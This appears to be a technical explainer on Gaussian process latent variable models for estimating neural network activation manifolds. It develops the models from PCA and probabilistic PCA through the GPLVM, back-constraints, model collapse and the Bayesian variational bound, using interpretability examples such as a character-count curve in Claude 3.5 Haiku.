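# Gaussian process latent variable models of neural network activation manifolds

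## What an activation manifold is and what a model of one must estimate

A neural network turns each input into long vectors of numbers called activations. These vectors often lie near a curve or surface of much lower dimension, which researchers call an activation manifold. A Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM) is a statistical model that estimates such a manifold from a sample of activation vectors. It estimates where each vector lies on the manifold, how the manifold runs through the larger space, and how uncertain both estimates are. Activation manifolds are of interest in interpretability research, which tries to use a network's internal numbers to work out what it has computed. Much of that research looks for one direction in activation space per concept, but networks often represent quantities such as a date or a position in a line of text along a curve.

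### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A typical transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Attention heads within a layer carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so each token's vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. An activation here is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals*, an essay on the shape of these vectors, gives their length as 2,304 numbers for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and 8,192 for Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody can interpret such a list directly, so researchers collect activations for many inputs and study the cloud of points they form.

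### Dimension and topology

A manifold is a set of points that looks like flat space from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A bent wire in a room has intrinsic dimension 1 because the distance from one end is enough to locate a point on the wire, even though locating that point in the room takes three coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22 for activations as a whole, rather than for a single quantity, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions across three families of models. Such estimates depend on scale because real activations scatter around any curve. At distances smaller than the scatter, a noisy curve looks like a cloud that fills every dimension.

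Topology covers the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. A straight wire has the same topology as a tangled one, but not as a closed ring. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) connects the topology of a concept with that of its activations. It treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, and assumes that each value has its own point in activation space, which moves continuously as the value changes. If the set of values is closed and bounded, a standard theorem then implies that the set and its activations have the same topology. An interval of values gives an open curve, a circle gives a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points. It is not always obvious which case applies. The average activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, but *Spokes,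 not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that they are seven discrete states and that a curve drawn through them is only interpolation.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic geometry

Topology ignores distance. Intrinsic geometry includes distances measured along the manifold, and extrinsic geometry describes how the manifold bends in the space around it. On a circle of radius 1, two opposite points are about 3.14 apart along the curve but only 2 apart in a straight line, which passes through the empty centre.

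Curvature can also be extrinsic or intrinsic. Extrinsic curvature measures how sharply the manifold turns in the surrounding space, and for a circle of radius r it equals 1/r. Intrinsic curvature measures whether distances within the manifold depart from flat geometry. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has only extrinsic curvature, because it unrolls without stretching. A sphere has both kinds. On a sphere, a triangle from the north pole to two points on the equator a quarter turn apart has three right angles, which is impossible on a flat surface. A curve has no intrinsic curvature, because any piece of it can be straightened without stretching. So for a quantity with one coordinate, the manifold's intrinsic geometry depends only on whether it closes into a loop and how the values are spaced along it.

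That spacing can be uneven. Modell and colleagues examined GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, using a sparse autoencoder (a method that splits activations into many candidate directions) to isolate the part that concerns years. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When they replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, distances along the curve and distances on the new scale had a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after calendar years had failed to fit, so the match describes the curve rather than confirming a prediction about it.

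Extrinsic geometry matters when changing activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. As the mean of the distribution went from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a curved path. Pushing activations in a straight line from the 300 end towards the 700 end took them off the path, and at the halfway point the predicted numbers were spread much too widely. Pushing them along a curve fitted to the path kept the predictions far closer to the target.

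### The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to combine the number of characters so far in the line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word. None of these is given in its input, which consists only of tokens. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, ..., 150. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the correct breaks with high probability.

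They then averaged the activations after layer 2 separately for each character count from 1 to 150, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first six directions accounted for 95% of the variance of the 150 averages, and in the first three the averages traced a curve much like a helix. Linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A helix can produce such a good linear fit because it advances steadily along its axis as it turns.

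PCA finds leading directions in any set of averages, whether or not the network uses them, so much of the evidence that Haiku uses these directions comes from the paper's interventions. Deleting the leading directions from an early layer worsened Haiku's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and swapped in the average activation for other character counts. The swap changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they confined it to the six-dimensional subspace.

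A character count needs only one coordinate but occupies six dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues give two arguments for why. The first is about resolution. If 150 counts lay on a straight ray, far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. The network also normalises the length of its vectors, which leaves mainly differences in direction. A curve that winds through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while their vectors stay similar in length. The second argument is about computation. An attention head compares the character count with the line width by applying linear maps to both and taking an inner product. In one dimension, a linear map can only rescale, so the product grows with both numbers. In several dimensions, the map can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the product peaks when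 the count is slightly below the width. In the head they examined most closely, this rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-aligned pairs from about 0.25 to nearly 1. Modell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that if later layers are to read z², z³ and so on, as well as a value z, by linear operations, the curve needs a further direction for each power.

The character-count curve also ripples, and a simplified case explains why. In this case, 150 unit vectors are arranged around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. Reproducing this pattern exactly takes about as many dimensions as there are vectors. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the five strongest Fourier components of the similarity pattern. A narrow peak built from so few components overshoots at its sides, so vectors a moderate distance apart have negative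 similarity and vectors further apart have positive similarity again. The averages from Haiku show the same alternation.

Character counting does not always take six dimensions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a replication on seven open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, three components hold 97.1% of the variance. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18 across models, and in GPT-2 a linear readout reached an R² of only 0.363. T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, while Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, which may explain part of the difference.

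### The estimation problem

The character-count curve runs through averages over known labels. Averaging removes the scatter of individual activations, and that scatter is considerable: classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from single activations after layer 1 had a root mean squared error of about 5 characters. For many quantities no labels exist either. The general problem starts from N activations y₁, …, y_N, each with D entries, and assumes that

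yₙ = f(xₙ) + εₙ.

Here xₙ is the latent position of activation n, an unobserved low-dimensional coordinate for its location on the manifold. The function f maps latent positions to activation space, and εₙ is noise. The analyst observes only the left-hand side and must estimate every xₙ, f, the size of the noise, and the uncertainty in each estimate.

Both f and the latent positions are unknown. If the positions were known, finding f would be ordinary regression, and if f were known, each position could be found by looking for the best-matching point on the curve. The data alone cannot determine both, because a sufficiently crooked curve passes through every activation and leaves no noise. The coordinates are also not unique, since stretching the latent axis and compensating in f gives the same curve. Methods that avoid estimating f have trouble with noise too. Modell and colleagues estimated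 distances along the manifold by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours, and they warn that a single false link across a gap causes enormous errors.

What the problem lacks is a preference for smooth mappings over crooked ones. A Gaussian process (GP) states that preference as a probability distribution over functions: the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With the mean set to zero, a GP depends only on its kernel, the function that gives the covariance of the values at two inputs. A common kernel is

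k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s sets the typical size of the function and the lengthscale ℓ sets how fast it varies.

With s = 1 and ℓ = 1, the kernel gives a correlation of 0.88 between f(0) and f(0.5), and of 0.01 between f(0) and f(3). If we learn that f(0) = 2, the expected value of f(0.5) rises from 0 to 1.76, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47. The expected value of f(3) rises only to 0.02, and its standard deviation stays at 1.00. With a lengthscale of 0.25, the correlation between f(0) and f(0.5) drops to 0.14, so observing f(0) gives little information even about f(0.5).

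The same calculation works for many noisy observations. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, k* the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x*, y the vector of observed values, and σ² the noise variance. The value at x* then has mean k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*. Because the variance does not contain y, the uncertainty about f depends only on the locations of the inputs, for a given kernel and noise level. A model of a mapping into D dimensions usually uses one GP per coordinate, all with the same kernel.

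### The noisy circle and three kinds of uncertainty

An artificial example with a known answer helps to keep the uncertainties apart. The noisy circle is a circle of radius 1 in a plane of a 64-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every coordinate. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in that plane, each activation is

yₙ = u cos θₙ + v sin θₙ + εₙ.

The latent position is the angle θₙ, the intrinsic dimension is 1 and the topology is a loop. The noise in each coordinate is small compared with the radius, but its typical length over all 64 coordinates is √(64 × 0.1²) = 0.8. Two activations with the same angle therefore lie about 1.1 apart, further than two noise-free points 60 degrees apart on the circle. Within the plane, the noise has a typical length of only 0.14, so the circle is still clear once a method finds the plane.

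Position uncertainty is uncertainty about where on the manifold one activation lies. If the analyst knows the circle exactly, almost only noise along the tangent shifts the estimated angle, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. Collecting more activations does not reduce this uncertainty. A longer curve for the same range of values would, because the same noise would cover a smaller part of the range. This is the resolution argument for Haiku's winding curve.

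Mapping uncertainty is uncertainty about where the manifold itself lies in activation space. Suppose now that the analyst knows the formula for the circle and the angles, which are evenly spread, but not u and v. Least squares then estimates each coordinate of the curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2/N), which is 0.01 for 200 activations and 0.001 for 20,000. A GP does not assume this formula, and its mapping uncertainty is larger along any arc with few activations. *Amortized Structured Stochastic Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (Tretiakov, Filippi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the epistemic uncertainty of the learned manifold, meaning the part that comes from a lack of knowledge.

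Observation noise is the scatter that would remain even if we knew the manifold exactly. On the noisy circle, it is 0.1 per coordinate by construction, and more data does not reduce it. In real activations, it includes everything the network encodes besides the quantity under study, so it has structure. Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday in natural text scatter by 0.65 of the circle's radius. After they subtracted the shift that the preceding text causes equally in all seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23. A model with independent, equal noise on every coordinate describes such scatter poorly.

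In an actual fit, the analyst knows neither the angles nor the circle. Errors in the estimated mapping cause errors in the estimated positions and vice versa, so a method that treats either as certain will understate the uncertainty of the other.

### The network's own uncertainty

Position uncertainty, mapping uncertainty and observation noise all concern an analyst's knowledge of the activations. The network's uncertainty about its input is a different quantity, which an activation can encode. For example, Gurnee and colleagues read Haiku's estimate of the character count from the nearest point on the curve, and its confidence in that estimate from the length of the activation's projection into the six-dimensional subspace. Sarfati and colleagues found that the spread of the predicted numbers has its own curve, roughly perpendicular to the curve for the mean. When the input switched abruptly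 from numbers around 300 to numbers around 700, the predictions soon centred on the new mean, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle, and the activations passed through the corresponding high-spread region. A latent variable model could locate an activation in that region with very little position uncertainty, even though the activation represents a wide range of possible next numbers.

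## From principal component analysis to the Gaussian process latent variable model

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives an exact solution for estimating latent positions and a mapping together when the mapping is linear. The Gaussian process latent variable model came from an alternative derivation of PCA that also works for curved mappings.

### PCA on the noisy circle

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average activation ȳ from every activation. It then computes the D × D covariance matrix

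S = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ȳ)(yₙ − ȳ)ᵀ

and its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue of each direction equals the variance along it. The q directions with the largest eigenvalues span the flat q-dimensional subspace closest to the activations, in the sense of the smallest total squared distance. An activation's coordinates in that subspace are its scores.

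On the noisy circle, each of the two directions in the circle's plane has variance 0.5 from the circle, because cos²θ averages one half over a full turn, and another 0.01 from noise. The other 62 directions have only the noise. With plenty of data, the eigenvalues are therefore 0.51 twice and 0.01 sixty-two times, for a total of 1.64. The first two components hold 1.02 of this, or about 62% of the variance. PCA has found the whole circle, even though 62% is well below the 95% that six components reach on the Haiku averages. Nearly all of the missing 38% is noise in directions outside the circle's plane. Averages contain much less of this noise, so analyses of them tend to give higher shares.

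The eigenvalues contain little information about shape. A filled disc of radius 1.41 with the same noise has exactly the same covariance as the noisy circle, although the disc is a surface and the circle is a curve. The eigenvalues also don't show that one coordinate is enough to locate a point on the circle. With only one component, PCA projects the circle onto a line segment and gives the same score to the points at angles θ and −θ from that line.

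A plot of the scores can still show the shape. Lawrence (2006), in *The Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, took an image of a handwritten 6 with 3,648 pixels and rotated it in steps of one degree. The resulting 360 images form a clear circle when plotted on their second and third principal components. But a person has to recognise the circle, and a plot can show at most three dimensions.

### Probabilistic PCA

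As a procedure, PCA has no probability model behind it. It therefore gives no error for a score and no probability for a new activation. Tipping and Bishop's *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (1999) supplied a model, which Roweis had proposed at about the same time. It is known as PPCA, and it assumes that

y = Wx + μ + ε.

The latent position x has q coordinates, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. W is a D × q matrix that maps positions linearly into activation space, μ is the centre of the data, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction.

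Since x and ε are Gaussian and the mapping is linear, y is Gaussian too. Integrating over all possible values of x gives it the mean μ and the covariance

C = WWᵀ + σ²I.

The matrix WWᵀ contributes variance in at most q directions. The term σ²I adds a small variance in every direction, so activations slightly off the subspace still have positive probability density.

Tipping and Bishop proved that the values of W with the highest likelihood span the same subspace as the leading principal components. The full solution sets μ to the average activation and σ² to the average of the D − q discarded eigenvalues, and

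W = U_q(Λ_q − σ²I)^½ R.

Here the columns of U_q are the q leading eigenvectors, Λ_q is a diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, and R is any rotation. The formula subtracts σ² because noise also contributes to the variance along the leading directions. R is arbitrary because rotating the latent coordinates and undoing the rotation in W leaves C unchanged.

Bayes' rule then turns an activation into a distribution over its latent position. With M = WᵀW + σ²I, this posterior is Gaussian with

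mean M⁻¹Wᵀ(y − μ) and covariance σ²M⁻¹.

As σ² goes to zero, the mean becomes the ordinary PCA projection. With positive noise, it lies slightly closer to the centre. The covariance does not depend on y, so every activation has the same uncertainty in its position.

On the noisy circle with q = 2, the fit gives σ² = 0.01, and the columns of W have length √0.5 = 0.71, so M is 0.51 times the identity. The posterior standard deviation of each latent coordinate is √(0.01/0.51) = 0.14, which corresponds to 0.1 in activation space. For a noise-free point on the circle, the posterior mean maps to radius 0.98 rather than 1. These are sensible estimates of where an activation lies in the plane, but PPCA treats the whole plane as the manifold, so its posterior spreads as much across the circle as along it.

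### A density that peaks where there are no activations

The fitted model also assigns a probability density to every point in activation space. In the circle's plane, this density depends only on the distance r from the centre and is proportional to exp(−r²/1.02). It is exp(1/1.02) ≈ 2.7 times as high at the centre as on the circle. The true density is about 10²⁰ times lower at the centre than on the circle, because an activation would need noise of ten standard deviations to get there.

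About 22% of new activations drawn from the fitted PPCA model fall within 0.5 of the centre in the plane, and another 11% fall more than 1.5 from it. Activations from the noisy circle almost never fall in either region. More data would not help, because the fitted covariance is already exactly right and every Gaussian density peaks at its mean.

The PPCA density can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether a straight push, like the one that took Llama's activations off their curved path, has left the manifold. When such a push crosses the noisy circle from one side to the other, the density rises until the push reaches the empty centre.

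### Integrating out the mapping

Lawrence's *Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models for Visualisation of High Dimensional Data* (2004) introduced the GPLVM, and he published a longer treatment in 2005. PPCA integrates over the latent positions and optimises the mapping, whereas the GPLVM gives the mapping a probability distribution, integrates over the mapping, and optimises the positions.

Collect the centred activations as the rows of an N × D matrix Y, and their latent positions as the rows of an N × q matrix X. Column d of Y then holds the d-th entry of every activation. *From Probabilistic PCA to the GPLVM*, an online derivation, starts by rewriting the linear model one column at a time:

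y_d = Xw_d + ε_d,

where w_d contains the q weights in row d of W. This has the same form as before, with X in the place of W. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, integrating over w_d gives y_d a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance XXᵀ + σ²I. This covariance is an N × N matrix that relates activations to one another, whereas C relates the coordinates of a single activation.

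| | Probabilistic PCA | Dual version |
|---|---|---|
| Integrates over | latent positions | mapping |
| Optimises | mapping W | latent positions X |
| Covariance matrix | D × D, between coordinates | N × N, between activations |
| Independent Gaussian vectors | N activations | D coordinates |

The entry of XXᵀ for two activations is the inner product of their latent positions, which is a kernel, namely the linear one. The weights no longer appear anywhere, so nothing prevents us from using another kernel. That substitution produces the GPLVM. Its log-likelihood is

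log p(Y|X) = −(DN/2) log 2π − (D/2) log|K| − ½ tr(K⁻¹YYᵀ), with K = k(X, X) + σ²I,

where k(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of latent positions. This is the likelihood of GP regression with one GP per coordinate and a shared kernel, except that the inputs are now unknown.

Integrating over the mapping penalises crooked curves that pass through every activation. The likelihood averages the probability of the data over all mappings drawn from the prior, rather than using only the best mapping for a given set of positions. If neighbouring positions have very different activations, few smooth mappings can produce the data, so the likelihood is low.

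The likelihood depends on the activations only through YYᵀ, the matrix of inner products between them. Lawrence showed that maximising the likelihood amounts to bringing K as close as possible to YYᵀ/D, as measured by a standard divergence between the Gaussians with these two covariances. For example, if two activations have entries with a typical size of 1 and a correlation of 0.88, the noise is negligible, and the kernel is a squared exponential with s = 1, then the likelihood is highest when their latent positions are half a lengthscale apart, because the kernel equals 0.88 at that distance. With a correlation of 0.5, the best distance is 1.18 lengthscales. With three or more activations, a low-dimensional arrangement usually cannot match every pair, so the optimum is a compromise.

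### Linear and curved mappings

With the linear kernel, the best positions have a closed form. Setting the gradient with respect to X to zero gives

X = U_q(Λ_q − σ²I)^½ R,

the same expression as for W in PPCA, except that U_q and Λ_q now come from the N × N matrix YYᵀ/D. The two eigenvalue problems are equivalent. If u is an eigenvector of YYᵀ with eigenvalue λ, multiplying YYᵀu = λu by Yᵀ gives

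(YᵀY)(Yᵀu) = λ(Yᵀu),

so Yᵀu is an eigenvector of YᵀY, which is N times the covariance matrix in PCA. The entries of u are proportional to the activations' scores along that direction. A linear GPLVM therefore returns the PCA scores, up to a rotation and a rescaling of each axis.

A mapping drawn from a Gaussian process with a linear kernel sends a line of latent positions to a straight line in activation space. With the squared-exponential kernel, each of the D activation coordinates is a separate smooth, nonlinear function of the latent position, so the same line maps to a curve that can bend through any number of the D dimensions. The curve is nearly straight when the lengthscale is much larger than the distances between latent positions.

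On the noisy circle, two noise-free points an angle Δ apart have inner product cos Δ. If the latent position is the angle itself and the lengthscale is 1, the squared-exponential kernel is proportional to exp(−Δ²/2). For points half a radian apart, both expressions equal 0.88. For points a quarter turn apart, the kernel gives 0.29 instead of 0, and for opposite points it gives 0.01 instead of −1. The kernel matches the circle at short range but makes distant parts nearly uncorrelated, so the data determine their relative positions. One latent coordinate is therefore enough to describe the curve, although a linear mapping needs two. Using a single coordinate creates a difficulty where the circle closes, because angles of 0.1 and 6.2 radians are close on the circle but far apart as numbers.

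### Fitting the model

With a curved kernel there is no closed form, and the positions have to come from numerical optimisation. The usual algorithm runs as follows.

1. Centre the activations and compute YYᵀ.
2. Use the first q PCA scores as starting positions, and choose starting values for the kernel parameters and the noise variance.
3. Compute K and its inverse. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to K is ½(K⁻¹YYᵀK⁻¹ − DK⁻¹).
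4. Combine this with the derivative of the kernel to get the gradient for each position and parameter, and move all of them uphill together.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising. Then restart from other positions and compare the results.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the derivative in step 4 is ∂k(x, x′)/∂x = −k(x, x′)(x − x′)/ℓ². It is close to zero when two positions coincide or are many lengthscales apart, so an activation's latent position is affected mainly by others at a moderate distance. In Lawrence's example, the signal variance and lengthscale started at 1 and the noise variance at e⁻¹, or about 0.37. He also subtracted half the sum of the squared latent coordinates from the log-likelihood. Without this penalty, doubling every position and the lengthscale would leave the objective unchanged. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the positions,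 but the method still gives only a single estimate of each position. Inferring a distribution over positions requires the Bayesian version of the model.

Once the latent positions are fitted, the variance formula from GP regression gives the mapping uncertainty at any point in the latent space, including points between the positions of activations. The uncertainty is the same for all D coordinates because they share a kernel. Lawrence plotted it as a grey background behind the latent positions, lighter where the mapping was more certain.

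Every gradient step inverts K, which takes a number of operations proportional to N³. That is about a billion operations per step for 1,000 activations and a trillion for 10,000, but the 150 Haiku averages would need only about 3 million. The length of the activations, D, matters much less because it affects only the computation of YYᵀ, which is done once. Optimisation can also take many steps. Lawrence's optimiser took 766 iterations on 100 points.

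Those 100 points were measurements from an oil pipeline, each with 12 numbers, and belonged to three known types of flow. Lawrence fitted two-dimensional latent positions without using the types, then guessed each point's type from its nearest neighbour in the latent space. The GPLVM made 4 errors, PCA made 20, and the best of four other methods made 6. On the full set of 1,000 points, the GPLVM made 1 error and PCA made 162. A faster version of the GPLVM, which fitted the kernel to a subset of the data at a time, made 24. These counts measure how well a latent space separates groups, not whether it has the right shape. A method could separate the three types of flow perfectly while distorting the arrangement of points within each.

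One of the 2004 experiments is closer to the problem of activation manifolds. Lawrence took 1,965 frames from a video of a face, each with 560 pixels, and fitted a single latent coordinate. He reasoned that because a video changes smoothly over time, its frames should trace roughly a curve through pixel space. He mapped 64 evenly spaced latent positions back to pixels and compared the resulting synthetic faces with the nearest real frames. He judged the result by eye and reported no measure of how well the coordinate recovered the order of the frames.

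### Local optima and symmetries

The log-likelihood of a curved GPLVM usually has many local optima, and the starting positions influence which one the optimiser reaches. PCA can give bad starting positions, as it does for the noisy circle with one latent coordinate. The first score flattens the circle, so activations from its two halves start at the same positions. To unroll the circle, the optimiser would have to move many of them past one another, and the likelihood may fall along the way. With two latent coordinates, the PCA scores already form a ring and this problem does not arise. Lawrence ran each of his 2004 experiments only once, with one random seed, so that he would not be tempted to pick the prettiest picture. This removed one bias, but single runs don't show how much the pictures would have varied between runs.

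Even a perfect optimiser could not determine the latent coordinates uniquely. The squared-exponential kernel depends only on distances between positions, so shifting, rotating or reflecting all of them gives the same likelihood. The penalty on squared coordinates fixes the shift and scale but leaves rotations and reflections free. With one latent coordinate, a character count could run from 1 to 150 in one fit and from 150 to 1 in another, equally good fit. Comparing two fits therefore requires either aligning their positions or using quantities that do not depend on the coordinates, such as the curve in activation space.

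### Nearby activations placed far apart

A smooth mapping guarantees that activations with nearby latent positions lie close together, but a GPLVM can still give two similar activations distant latent positions. The fitted manifold then passes through the same region of activation space twice.

Lawrence fitted a Gaussian process latent variable model to motion-capture data of a person who starts from standing and runs for about three strides, becoming more upright along the way. Since the poses repeat with each stride, a faithful latent path would loop with each stride and drift slowly as the posture changes. With two latent dimensions, the fitted path broke into several pieces. A spiral in two dimensions has to squeeze its inner turns or cross itself, and breaking the path gave a higher likelihood. Using three latent dimensions eased the problem.

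Back-constraints, which Lawrence developed with Quiñonero Candela, prevent such tears by making each latent position a smooth function of its activation. One choice is

xₙ = Σₘ aₘ k_b(yₙ, yₘ),

where k_b is a second kernel, which compares activations, and the optimiser adjusts the weights aₘ instead of the positions. Similar activations then have to get similar positions. With this constraint, the running data formed a single squashed spiral, in which the place along each turn tracked the stride and the drift tracked the posture.

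The constrained fit had a log-likelihood of 1,000, against 1,543 for the torn one. Some drop was expected, because a constraint can only lower the best achievable likelihood. But an analyst who ran several restarts and kept the fit with the highest likelihood would have kept the torn path. Lawrence adds that the torn model was not overfitting in the usual sense, because it still gave a smooth mapping that generalised well.

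Back-constraints also helped with recordings of ten vowel sounds. The PCA initialisation did not separate the vowels at all, and the fit without back-constraints scattered each vowel over several places. Back-constraints alone were not enough for data from a robot that drove round a loop while recording signal strengths from 30 wireless access points, because the path they produced was noisy. A prior that favoured smooth movement over time gave a tighter path but left a gap where the loop should have closed, and the gap closed only when the two were combined.

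A back-constraint cannot map a loop to one latent coordinate without folding it, because every continuous function from a circle to a line gives some pair of opposite points the same value. On the noisy circle, this fold is worse than the tear it replaces, because a single latent position has to represent two opposite angles. A second latent coordinate or a circular latent space can avoid the fold. The width of k_b also matters. Noise alone puts activations on the noisy circle about 1.1 apart, so a much narrower kernel would treat nearly all of them as unrelated and constrain very little. Lawrence set the width by hand in the motion-capture example.

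### Model collapse

A GPLVM can also fail through model collapse. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Model Collapse in Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, define this as latent positions that become too alike, or that distort or lose important features of the data. They trace it to two causes, a badly chosen noise variance and a kernel that is too inflexible.

With a linear kernel, the best latent positions have a closed-form solution. Their spread along each latent axis is proportional to √(λ − σ²), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of YYᵀ/D and σ² is the noise variance. If an analyst fixes σ² above λ, the square root has no real value, and the best solution gives every activation the coordinate zero on that axis, because the assumed noise already accounts for all the variance in that direction. If σ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue, every position collapses to zero.

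For 200 activations from the noisy circle, the two leading eigenvalues of YYᵀ/D are both about 1.59, and the maximum-likelihood noise variance σ² is about 0.0098. The latent positions then form a ring of radius 0.126. Fixing σ² at 1 shrinks the radius to 0.077, and fixing it above 1.59 collapses the ring to a point. Both axes collapse at the same σ² because their eigenvalues are equal; otherwise, the axis that explains less variance would collapse first as σ² increased.

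Li and colleagues also prove that when σ² equals the average of the discarded eigenvalues, the global optimum is the only stable maximum. The other solutions are saddle points, which an optimiser can usually leave. This supports learning the noise variance along with the positions, as Lawrence's algorithm does. The proof covers only linear mappings, which can be fitted without an optimiser, so the evidence for curved mappings comes from an experiment.

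Researchers fitted a GPLVM of their own design to 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, either fixing the noise variance or learning it. When they fixed the variance, raising its value made more of the 50 latent axes collapse to zero and made the latent positions less useful for telling the digits apart. The starting value made little difference when they learned the variance. This agrees with the linear theory, though their model also has a prior that pulls latent positions towards zero, which probably contributes to the collapse when the assumed noise is large.

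The argument about kernels is that a squared-exponential kernel with one lengthscale cannot describe a mapping that has both slow trends and repeating patterns, so the latent positions have to bend to compensate. Li and colleagues replace it with a spectral mixture kernel, a weighted sum of terms of the form

exp(−2π²v²Δ²) cos(2πmΔ)

for positions a distance Δ apart, with a frequency m and a width v to learn for each term. With enough terms, such a sum can approximate any kernel that depends only on the difference between positions. A single term with v = 0 and m = 1/2π is exactly cos Δ, the similarity pattern of the noisy circle. With that kernel, the angles 0.1 and 6.2 would have a correlation of 0.98, so the circle could close even though its latent coordinate lies on a line.

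To test the kernel, Li and colleagues generated 500 points in 100 dimensions from an S-shaped set of two-dimensional latent positions. They used a squared-exponential kernel for the mapping in one dataset and the sum of a squared-exponential and a periodic kernel in another. After they aligned the estimated positions with the true ones, two models with flexible kernels recovered the S better than two models without, most clearly on the dataset with the periodic part. But inflexibility cannot explain why the less flexible models also did worse on the first dataset, which came from a squared-exponential kernel. Li and colleagues attribute this to the inducing points, a small set of extra latent inputs that those two models use to reduce computation and must also optimise. They add that giving one of the two a spectral mixture kernel could make its results worse. Optimisation problems therefore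 seem to account for a good part of the difference.

The benefit on real data varied widely. Li and colleagues measured how often the nearest neighbour in a two-dimensional latent space had the same label. On MNIST, their model reached 79.5%, compared with 56.7% for a Bayesian GPLVM with a standard kernel, 36.5% for PCA and 34.4% for another GPLVM built for large datasets. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, their model scored 29.0% and PCA 26.7%. On counts of bicycles crossing four New York bridges, with weekday or weekend as the label, their model scored 84.6% and PCA 84.1%, while the two older GPLVMs did worse than PCA.

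## How the Bayesian version infers distributions over latent positions

The original GPLVM gives each activation a single latent position without an error estimate. Even an analyst who knows the noisy circle exactly can locate an activation on it only to within about 0.1 radians, yet the fitted positions look exact. The GP variance formula also treats these positions as known inputs, which distorts the mapping uncertainty. *Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model* (Titsias and Lawrence, 2010) replaced each position with a distribution and averaged over it.

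Optimised positions can also overfit, as Damianou, Titsias and Lawrence (2014) point out in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models*. The number of positions grows with the number of activations, and the objective does not penalise placing them precisely. In the linear fit to 200 activations from the noisy circle, the fitted noise variance was 0.0098 rather than 0.01, mainly because the positions had absorbed the noise in the circle's plane. More latent coordinates would absorb noise in more directions. Adding a coordinate cannot lower the best value of the objective, since the optimiser can set the new coordinate to zero for every activation and recover the old fit. In practice the objective usually rises with each added coordinate, so analysts could not use it to choose the number of coordinates. They had to choose by hand or by cross-validation,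 which tests each candidate number on activations left out of the fit.

### The variational bound

The Bayesian GPLVM starts from a prior on the latent positions, under which every coordinate of every xₙ is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Ideally, we would then compute the probability of the data averaged over all possible positions,

p(Y) = ∫ p(Y|X) p(X) dX,

and the posterior p(X|Y). Neither has a closed form for a curved mapping, because the positions appear inside the inverse and the determinant of the N × N kernel matrix.

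Titsias and Lawrence approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution,

q(X) = Πₙ N(xₙ | μₙ, Sₙ),

where each Sₙ is a diagonal matrix. The mean μₙ serves as the estimated position of activation n, and the square roots of the entries of Sₙ are its standard deviations. For any choice of means and variances,

log p(Y) ≥ E_q[log p(Y|X)] − KL(q(X)‖p(X)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals KL(q(X)‖p(X|Y)), the divergence of q from the true posterior. Variational inference adjusts q to raise the right-hand side, which narrows this gap and so brings q closer to the posterior.

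The KL term in the bound is the charge for precision that the original objective lacks. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance S, it equals

½(μ² + S − 1 − log S).

The KL divergence of q from the prior is zero when the two are equal. When q is centred on the prior mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 1.8, and making the standard deviation ten times smaller adds about 2.3.

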